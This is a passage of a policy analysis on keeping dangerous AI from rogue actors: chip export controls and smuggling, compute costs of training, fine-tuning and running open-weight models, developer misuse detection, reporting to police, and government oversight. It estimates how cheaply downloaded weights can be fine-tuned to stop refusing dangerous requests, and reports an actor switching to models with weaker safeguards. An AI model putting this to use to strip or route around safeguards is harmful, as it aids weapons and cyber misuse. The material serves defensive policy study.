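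Governments also cannot count on the average lag, because they do not control when a foreign company publishes its weights and may never learn of a theft. Planning on six months is reasonable for a harm that a country can absorb, but for one it can't, it is safer to assume the shortest lag in the range, which was zero in 2024.

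## Can chips be kept from rogue actors?

Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. If governments could decide who gets chips, a few months' lead in models would matter less, because someone could have the weights but be unable to use them. This works only if rogue actors need enough chips for someone to notice.

### Why governments try to control chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for using compute as a point of control. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models and send them anywhere, but chips are physical objects. The paper calls compute excludable because a government can stop a shipment of chips, and a chip in one company's data center isn't available to another. Compute is also quantifiable, since people can count chips and measure how many operations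 they perform. At large scale it is detectable, because thousands of chips in one place draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. Cottier and Bye relied on this when they estimated the size of Huawei's Horinger site from its cooling units.

The supply chain also depends on very few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. To make them, it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print tiny patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. According to American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, firms from Japan, Germany and South Korea also have a decisive advantage in the machinery and facilities for making chips. A handful of friendly governments could therefore cut off most of the supply of new chips if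 they agreed to.

Withholding lithography machines does nothing about chips that companies have already sold, however. That was about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025.

Sastry and colleagues discuss several ways to use this control. Governments could keep an international registry of AI chips or require cloud companies to report large training runs. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data, to stop anyone from linking large numbers of them into one machine. But Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, and they warn that small specialized models could still be dangerous. The protection their approach gives therefore depends on how much harm someone can do with a few chips.

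### Treating chips like uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a plan for keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors, by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They compare AI chips to the fissile material in nuclear weapons, and argue that governments should know reliably where high-end chips are and stop smugglers from taking them to rogue actors. Officials would monitor shipments, keep inventories, tell allies about suspicious orders and verify that owners decommission obsolete chips. Manufacturers would update the chips' firmware, the basic software built into them, to let them report their location.

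The plan's other two parts are protecting model weights from theft and getting AI companies to detect malicious use. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect chip tracking to restrain a superpower. They rely instead on deterrence, in which rival states threaten to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country dominance.

Uranium is an imperfect precedent for controlling chips because chips, unlike uranium, can be used remotely. A company can rent chips that are on another continent. Millions of AI chips are also in ordinary commercial use, and a terrorist group needs very few of them to run a model.

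### American rules in December 2026

According to the think tank CNAS (2025), the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019, restricted exports of AI chips in 2022, and tightened the chip controls in each of the next three years. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped compute exports to most countries, but the Trump administration withdrew those caps. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could ship its H200 chips to China, according to Reuters' *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled in a China chip and spy* (2026).

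*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later, Washington was still approving H200 exports case by case, though Nvidia had stopped selling them. But Nvidia made $2.4 billion in one quarter selling less advanced chips in China.

Congress is considering tighter rules. On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which contains three measures on chips. None of the three was law yet, but Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days.

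The AI Overwatch Act would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, to China for 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and would give them 150 days to align their rules with America's. Negotiators softened the bill, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright from doing so.

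The third measure, the Chip Security Act, comes closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. According to Faisal, it would require the Commerce Department to make companies either track where advanced chips go abroad or keep checking their inventories. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's options as facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves.

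The time a chip takes to reply to a message limits how far away it can be, because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can reply to correctly, and times the reply. Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 15 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in mainland China. Slow connections can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. If a smuggler disconnects the chip, the owner will have to explain why it stopped replying, but the chip will still work unless the manufacturer has designed it to shut down.

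In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. It has since announced that customers outside the United States who run AI clouds must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

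The requirement may turn out to be weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, and let it choose inspections instead of signals. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, notes that the inspections had only to be "periodic". Surprise matters because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow or move chips before they arrive. The requirement also covered only exported or transferred chips, so it would miss those already installed abroad unless they change hands or move again.

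### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smugglers have evaded the existing controls on a large scale. The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) jointly reported on 16 November that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. At a Senate hearing in December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

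In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) ("US media: several US cybersecurity companies support a bill to prevent smuggling of AI chips to China and other countries"). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was relaying a report by the American broadcaster NBC. If each chip cost $50,000 including its share of the server, which is a rough guess, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips. If each were as fast as an H100, together they would equal at least 5% of China's compute.

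Another case shows how long enforcement takes. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. Yet Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the same assumed price, that is nearly 16,000 chips.

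Importing chips into another country doesn't prove that anyone sent them on to China. As of 11 November 2026, prosecutors had charged neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), though the Justice Department had a criminal investigation under way. Whether or not the chips reached China, Megaspeed got a supplier's products even though that supplier had refused to sell to it. The investigation has lasted around two years, while open-weight models usually catch up with the frontier in less than one.

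Some buyers get chips despite being on government blacklists themselves, according to procurement records reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026). Known cases don't measure the total amount of smuggling, because they leave out smugglers who haven't been caught, but they show that thousands of chips can be diverted before the authorities respond.

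### Renting chips abroad

A company that can't import chips may be able to rent them elsewhere. Chinese AI firms use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers, and location checks would not reveal this because the chips are where their owners say they are. The defense bill would make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access. In June 2026 the department closed a possible loophole for sending advanced chips through third countries to countries under an American arms embargo, but that change concerned the export of the chips themselves.

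A licensing rule for remote access would be harder to enforce than one for chip shipments. A data center can have thousands of customers, and one of them may be renting through a shell company or reselling access. Enforcement would therefore depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are.

Someone who only wants to use a model may not have to rent chips, because they can pay per request for a model that a cloud service runs. In a Fortune commentary, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. But the company running the model can see the requests, so a careful attacker has a reason to get their own chips.

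### What could terrorists do with 2,000 GPUs?

In December 2023, Steven Levy of Wired asked LeCun about criminals and terrorists using open-source AI. LeCun answered that they would need money, talent and "2,000 GPUs somewhere that nobody can detect", Business Insider reported. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. LeCun added that not even China had such resources, because of the American embargo.

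He was wrong about China. A year later, DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model and reported that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The final training run took about two months and would have cost $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier research and experiments.

Whether 2,000 GPUs is a reasonable estimate for terrorists depends on what they want to do. They might train a new model, fine-tune a downloaded one (adjust its weights with some extra training) or just run it. The estimates below use Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, as an example. They assume that an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, about 40% of its peak at the precision commonly used.

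The training cost follows from a standard approximation:

operations = 6 × weights used for each token × tokens in the training text

Large models like Kimi K3 use only some of their weights for each token. Suppose a model of its size uses 100 billion weights per token and is trained on 40 trillion tokens. Training would then take 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Both numbers are guesses, but the total would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the comparison with fine-tuning.

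| Task | H100s | Time | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model with as much compute as GPT-6 Astra | 300,000 | 90 days | $2 billion |
| Train a model the size of Kimi K3 | 7,700 | 90 days | $50 million |
| Fine-tune all of Kimi K3's weights | 640 | 1 day | $46,000 |
| Fine-tune a small set of added weights | 32 | 1 day | $2,300 |
| Run Kimi K3 | 24 | 1 day | $1,700 |

Memory determines the chip counts in the last three rows. Kimi K3's weights alone fill about 18 H100s, and 24 leaves room for the model's working data. Fine-tuning every weight takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 45 terabytes in total, because the training program stores several numbers for each one. Another method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, so it needs only a few more chips than running the model does. Someone could use either method to train a model not to refuse dangerous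 requests, although doing it well would also take suitable data and some skill.

LeCun's figure of 2,000 H100s is far too low for training a frontier model, but far more than a group would need to use one. With that many chips, it would take 37 years to match the computation that went into GPT-6 Astra, and nearly a year to train the hypothetical model the size of Kimi K3. But full fine-tuning requires only about a third as many, and running the model requires less than an eightieth. A group willing to use a model about a year behind the frontier may need only a gaming graphics card.

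Small specialized models also take little compute to train. At these speeds, 2,000 H100s could train AlphaFold, which took 10^20 operations, in about two minutes, and one H100 could do it in three days.

LeCun's condition that nobody can detect the chips is also easier to meet than it sounds. Going by the efficiency of Colossus 2 and Horinger, 2,000 H100e would draw between 1.7 and 4.2 megawatts, about as much as a few thousand American homes. An electricity company would notice a new customer of that size but might not know what the power was for. The 24 chips needed to run Kimi K3 fit in three servers. A criminal could rent them by the hour under a false name, or buy them for perhaps a million dollars.

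So chip controls mainly restrict training, though they also limit the scale at which someone can use a model. Twenty-four chips can run one copy of Kimi K3, which can handle multiple requests at once, while 2,000 could run more than 80 copies. The number of copies matters for attacking thousands of companies, but hardly matters for getting advice on making a single weapon.

Chip controls may affect terrorists most through the laboratories whose models they download. If controls slow Chinese developers, the best open-weight models will be weaker, and so will whatever a terrorist group can run. By the formula used earlier, halving a developer's compute would put it another seven and a half months behind if training costs fall threefold a year. The effect could be smaller in practice, because developers with little compute have made up for much of that through distillation and better methods.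 Smuggled and rented chips also reduce the effect by giving those laboratories more compute.

Even training will take fewer chips over time. Matching GPT-6 Astra in 90 days now takes about 150 times as many chips as LeCun's 2,000 H100s. If better algorithms and data keep making training 2 to 2.8 times as efficient each year, 2,000 H100s will be enough in five to seven years. More capable models will exist by then, but a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra will be no less dangerous in the wrong hands.

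### Training across many small sites

Large training runs are easier to detect because their chips are close together. If developers could spread a run over many small sites, it would be much harder to detect from satellite images and power records, and limits on linking chips inside a data center would be much less effective.

Training a model across distant sites is difficult because the chips must exchange so much data. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different text, and the groups combine their updates to the weights after every step, usually within seconds. For a model with 72 billion weights at two bytes each, one update is 144 gigabytes, which would take more than three hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Decentralized training reduces this communication by having each site work alone for many steps and then exchange a heavily compressed summary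 of what changed.

Training a model on widely separated chips works at a modest scale. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by machines connected over the ordinary internet. Its developers called the training run the largest of its kind. By the standard approximation, it took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a seventh of what DeepSeek used for V3 and roughly a two-thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra.

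The gap could narrow quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with 4.3-fold a year for notable models in general. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five years. But they started from almost nothing, and such growth usually slows once the organizers have to find tens of thousands of chips.

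Memory limits how small the sites can be. At 16 bytes per weight, a server with eight H100s can train a model of only about 40 billion weights by itself. Training a model the size of Kimi K3 at a single site would take around 560 H100s. Developers can split the model between sites instead, but the sites must then exchange data during every training step, which is very inefficient over slow connections.

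Spreading chips across many sites doesn't reduce the number needed. To match GPT-6 Astra's compute in a year, an organizer would need about 75,000 H100s even if decentralized training wasted no compute. Terrorists could hardly recruit thousands of volunteers with expensive servers and keep the purpose secret. A state could much more easily spread the chips across, for instance, 38 sites of 2,000 each, none drawing more power than a large factory. Satellites might miss those sites, but the state would still have to get the chips past export controls or make them itself.

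## Can developers and cloud companies see misuse?

People who can't get enough chips to run a strong model have to use one on somebody else's computers, where the operator may be able to watch them. Premise 4 depends on those who hold the compute being able to see misuse and cut it off. In 2026 developers found spies, missile engineers and the operators of a network of fake dating apps among their customers. But they often found them only after weeks of use, and nobody knows how many others they missed.

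### What each party can see

A developer that runs its own closed model can see misuse most clearly, because every request and answer passes through its systems. A cloud company that only rents out chips knows much less. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to work out whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute the job has used. Training tends to keep the same chips busy for weeks, for instance, while the compute used to run a model rises and falls with demand. The cloud company would need direct access to the customer's code and data to find out what data the customer trained on.

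| Who | What they can normally see | What they can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer running a closed model | Requests, answers, account and payment details | Refuse requests, close accounts, tell the police |
| Cloud company renting out chips | Who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, roughly what kind of job it is | Cut off the customer |
| Government | Whatever companies must report or choose to share, plus its own intelligence | Investigate, prosecute, warn victims |
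| Anyone, when a downloaded model runs on private hardware | Nothing | Nothing until the user does something visible elsewhere |

Cloud companies are therefore better placed to notice someone secretly training a frontier model than someone misusing a downloaded one. Heim and colleagues designed their scheme for customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. A group running Kimi K3 on 24 rented H100s would pay about $1,700 a day and would look to the cloud company much like a small business running a chatbot.

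Developers of closed models can sometimes see misuse that governments can't. As Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) points out, governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually pieced together what they know about weapons programs from recovered hardware and public sources. A developer may notice such a program while the program's engineers are still writing the software.

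### How a developer finds and stops a misuser

Most detection starts with classifiers, programs that score text for signs of a particular kind of misuse. Anthropic runs them on users' requests and on Claude's answers, either before or after the user receives those answers. If a score is high enough, the system can block the answer or flag the conversation for closer review.

A single conversation is often weak evidence of misuse. Anthropic banned a Russian procurement manager who had used Claude to obtain goods for customers who were probably military, but each request, such as a price inquiry or a supplier search, looked like ordinary office work. The fake dating apps' instructions to Claude likewise read like those of a normal role-playing service, and no single exchange showed that the apps' customers believed they were talking to real people.

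Developers therefore also look for patterns across a whole account, or across accounts that seem to belong together. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to group similar conversations. It also uses hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes many conversations and then summarizes the summaries. These methods let an investigator spot a suspicious pattern without reading thousands of messages.

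According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, human investigators then review what the person was doing, try to establish who is behind it, and ban the accounts. Anthropic uses the findings to improve its classifiers and, where relevant, shares them with governments and others. Some leads come from outside the company, as when researchers at the All Eyes on Wagner project tipped off Anthropic about a Russian-run propaganda operation. In the Central African Republic, the operation used Claude to write material for a local radio station.

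A ban doesn't necessarily keep someone out. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that let virologists use Claude in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic can also make suspicious users verify their identity, and it bans those who fail.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. This shows that the company can act on a large scale, but the total is weak evidence about dangerous misuse because it covers violations of any Anthropic policy, including the rules on which countries may use Claude.

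### What developers caught, and when

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few. Such cases have since become more common. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 67.3% had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

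Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It gives few dates for when investigators first noticed them, so the best guide to how long detection took is what the users had done by the time Anthropic banned them.

In several hacking cases, the attackers had broken into some of their targets. Russian-speaking spies, whom Anthropic links to the state-backed group Midnight Blizzard, had targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They had copied email from at least eight organizations and taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. A French-speaking activist working alone had attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and other targets over about a month, and had got into at least 14. The activist then built a website where anyone could look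 up people linked to a political movement. A group in China that included two undergraduates had targeted about 50 organizations and taken citizens' names and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

Detection would have to happen within hours to prevent some of these thefts. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from first access to bulk theft within hours at one software company. At another victim, they used a single stolen credential to gain full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. An investigator who noticed this the next morning would be too late to stop the data from being stolen, but could warn the victims and prevent further attacks.

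Developers have more time to detect misuse when it has to continue for months before it causes harm. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the group and has no evidence that it had fielded a working weapon by then, but the group had already built simulation software that it could run without Claude.

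A developer may see propaganda before the public does. Anthropic closed the account of a French advertising agency that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The operation had lasted several months, as the agency had registered the sites in mid-2025, but few real people seem to have paid attention. A Russian campaign that OpenAI stopped in August 2026 also reached fairly small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

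In October OpenAI reported a more successful campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russians had set up a fake research center in Latin America, where the local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, so OpenAI could read their own accounts of work that mostly took place outside ChatGPT. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 for its impact, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). An Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped at the same time had placed almost 100 articles under false names.

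The distillation campaigns show that a developer can detect misuse and still lose most of what it wanted to protect. Anthropic attributes to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned one large set of accounts, Alibaba moved to another. Even if each exchange contained only a thousand tokens, the total would be 151 billion tokens, nearly forty times the amount that was enough to distill DeepSeek's R1.

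### Hard cases in biology

Misuse is hardest to recognize in biology, where a missed case could also do the most damage. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus more harmful. The application came from apparently civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and told the authorities and other AI companies what it found.

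Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's better models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher could use only two of its weakest models, which Anthropic believes gave only limited help.

In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had built the classifier to stop novices from making known biological weapons, but these were professional scientists working on new molecules that might become medicines. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It concludes that a classifier can't reliably distinguish good intentions from bad in advanced biology, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users. Such programs depend on knowing who the users are and where they work,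 as well as reading their requests.

### What the reports leave out

Developers' reports describe only the misuse that developers found, so they cannot show what share of misuse goes undetected. A report with many cases could mean that detection is good or that misuse is common. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and it has a commercial interest in showing that closed models are safer than open ones.

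Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except for one distillation case. This is encouraging, since those models also have the strongest safeguards. Z.ai tried to use Fable to improve its own model's hacking skills, then gave up and switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Strong safeguards at one company can therefore push misuse elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the same people may use different models at different stages of an operation, in which case each developer sees only part of it.

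### A thousand offenders among a billion users

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose an AI service has a billion users and one in a million, or 1,000 in total, is malicious. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 malicious users and about a million innocent ones.

offenders caught = 1,000 × 99% = 990

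innocent users flagged = 999,999,000 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one in a thousand flagged users is an offender, and ten offenders go undetected. If the service reported everyone it flagged, the police would have about a million innocent people to investigate.

A further check helps a great deal. If investigators reviewed every flagged account and were also right about 99% of offenders and 99.9% of innocent people, they would be left with 980 offenders and about 1,000 innocent users. That optimistically assumes their mistakes are independent of the detector's, when both might misclassify, for example, a novelist writing about a poisoner.

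The extra check also takes a lot of work. At five minutes per account, checking a million accounts would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 40 people. A large company could easily hire that many reviewers if it checked each user once a year. But if the detector produced a million new false alarms every day, the company would need more than 10,000 reviewers.

Common offenses are much easier to find. If one user in a thousand were committing fraud, the same detector would catch 990,000 fraudsters and wrongly flag about 999,000 other people, so about half of its alarms would be correct. This is one reason to expect monitoring to work better against scams and large-scale distillation than against the rare terrorist.

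How much harm the false alarms do depends on how the company responds. Refusing to answer one question does little harm to an innocent person, so a developer can let a classifier block dangerous requests automatically. Closing an account is more serious, and calling the police is more serious still, so each step needs better evidence than the last.

### When to tell the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in September, alleging that the company had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and chosen not to tell police. If that is true, OpenAI saw signs of danger about eight months before the attack but failed in deciding how to respond.

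No court has ruled on the allegations. The case centers on a duty to warn that no court has ever applied to an AI company, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). The province's attorney general has asked the Canadian government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

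*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison, and the number doesn't show how many referrals were justified or how many dangerous users the company failed to report. OpenAI is due to start publishing safety reports in early 2027. A legal duty to report would probably raise the number of referrals. If the duty were too broad, though, companies would protect themselves by reporting almost everyone they flagged, and the police would face the false alarms from the example above.

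### Identity checks for cloud customers

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, a process called "know your customer". In 2023 an essay in the magazine Asterisk proposed that data centers do the same for anyone training a large model, mainly to keep out criminal organizations and rogue states. There was little regulation of cloud access at the time, even when Chinese customers rented chips subject to American export controls, according to ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*.

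A company keeps more control over chips it rents out than over chips it sells. Once an exporter ships a chip, it can't directly control who gets the chip next, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, Heim and Egan use this contrast to argue for customer checks.

Heim and colleagues developed the idea most fully in 2024. They wanted cloud companies to take on four jobs: keeping models secure, recording who uses how much compute, verifying customers and what they do, and cutting off those who break the rules. They compared cloud companies to airlines, which governments already require to check passengers' identities and sometimes to refuse boarding. They built on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those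 training highly capable models. Heim and colleagues proposed extending this to American customers who use compute at frontier scale. They also warned that developers could move to countries with weaker rules unless other governments joined in.

The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed rule but not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. As of December 2026, no general American rule appears to require cloud companies to verify the identity of everyone who rents AI chips. The defense bill's licensing rule for remote access would force cloud companies to find out more about some foreign customers, but Congress has not yet passed it. Existing duties are narrower. For example, American companies may not serve people or organizations under US sanctions, and cloud companies must report child sexual abuse material.

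Many cloud companies collect identity information anyway, for billing and to prevent fraud. But the person who opened an account may not be the one using it, and a customer with no criminal record can still be planning a crime. Identity checks are most useful when a job is so large that only a few organizations could pay for it. They also give investigators a name to start from after an attack.

### Monitoring and privacy

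A developer that can detect terrorists among its users can also read what everyone else writes. Anthropic's report describes how, in 2026, the company discovered that Moonshot had been secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded footage of a single person from surveillance cameras around Chengdu. Anthropic learned about this operation because the customer had unknowingly sent an American company material that was never meant to leave China. An ordinary user's medical questions or business plans could be exposed just as easily.

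Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay runs into this conflict, because it promises both help for law enforcement and a private mode that even Meta cannot read, without explaining how the two fit together. Meta could still tell police that someone had an account and perhaps how much they used it, but even with a court order it could not hand over what that person asked the AI. Zuckerberg compares the private mode to WhatsApp, where encryption prevents Meta from reading messages. But someone who gets a threat on WhatsApp can report it, while a private conversation with an AI involves no other person who could.

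Laws that gave governments access to private data could be challenged in American courts. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) argues that monitoring cloud computing raises serious constitutional concerns if it requires access to encrypted user data or forces companies to build ways to decrypt it. Lu examines these concerns under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and the First, which protects speech. Heim and colleagues try to avoid the problem by relying mostly on information cloud companies already have, such as bills and chip use. This protects privacy better but doesn't show what people ask a model.

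Several techniques could reduce the conflict between protecting privacy and detecting misuse. Clio shows analysts summaries of groups of conversations, with personal details removed, so they can look for new kinds of misuse without reading individual messages. An investigator still has to identify an account and look at what its owner wrote before banning them. Anthropic believes it must keep some user data to detect biological misuse, but business customers want their data deleted immediately.

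The researcher Yonadav Shavit has proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of their work during training. A regulator could compare processed versions of these snapshots with the developer's declarations, without seeing the developer's most sensitive secrets. Heim and colleagues also discuss confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted in a protected area that even the data center's owner can't read. The chip can produce a signed record of which program is running there. With more research, customers might be able to use this method to prove specific facts about a training run, such as that they had carried out a required safety test, without revealing their data or code.

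The same hardware could support a private mode with some safeguards. A classifier could run inside the protected area next to the model and block dangerous requests without anyone at Meta reading them. It would work best on requests that are dangerous in themselves and much less well on misuse that shows up only across many accounts, as with the dating apps, because investigators could not compare the conversations. Meta could have the classifier send alerts about serious cases, but then the mode would no longer be fully private, and if real offenders were as rare as in the example above, nearly all the alerts would be about innocent people.

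## Can governments direct the companies that hold the compute?

Premise 5 is that governments can act through the companies that develop AI, even though they learn much of what these companies see only if the companies tell them. Governments would have to find out early what a new model can do, get access to it for defense, and stop a release or a line of research that looked too dangerous. A government that owned enough computers could do some of this alone, but no government seems to own anything close to what the leading companies have.

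### How much compute governments own

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and other researchers collected records of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and classified them by owner. They counted a system as private if a company owned it, public if a government body or university did, and mixed if it had owners from both sectors or if a government had supplied more than a quarter of a private project's funding. The private share of computing performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

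The records cover an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Companies publish less about their machines than public owners do, so the missing systems are probably mostly private and the true public share is probably below 15%. Governments' own share is lower still, because the public category includes universities. China may be an exception, because this method seems to count state-owned companies' machines as private even though Beijing controls those companies.

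Governments have since built or ordered larger machines. JUPITER, which opened at Germany's Jülich research center in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100, and Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has about 5,400 similar chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has roughly 60 times as much compute as JUPITER. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a joint project with Nvidia and Oracle that is to have 100,000 newer chips, equivalent to nearly 250,000 H100s. That would be about a sixth of Colossus 2's compute.

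A government with exclusive use of JUPITER would need about three years to match the computation that went into GPT-6 Astra. Testing someone else's model takes far less computation. JUPITER could run about a thousand copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, and a few dozen would be enough for most tests. Several governments therefore have enough computing power to test frontier models if developers give them access, but they would struggle to train their own. Governments can also rent computing power from cloud companies, but they then depend on those companies like any other customer.

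### What Washington can ask and what it can order

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Developers can decline, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The administration finalized its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders couldn't tell what officials test for or what happens when a model does badly.

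Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department used a power that does bind companies when it issued the short-lived export control directive on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export law is probably the quickest way for the US government to restrict a finished model, because it is already in force and carries penalties. But it governs who may receive a technology, so it is much better suited to keeping a model from foreigners than to controlling what an American company trains or studies at home.

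The broadest agreement is also voluntary. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, empower the staff who oversee this, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review progress. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

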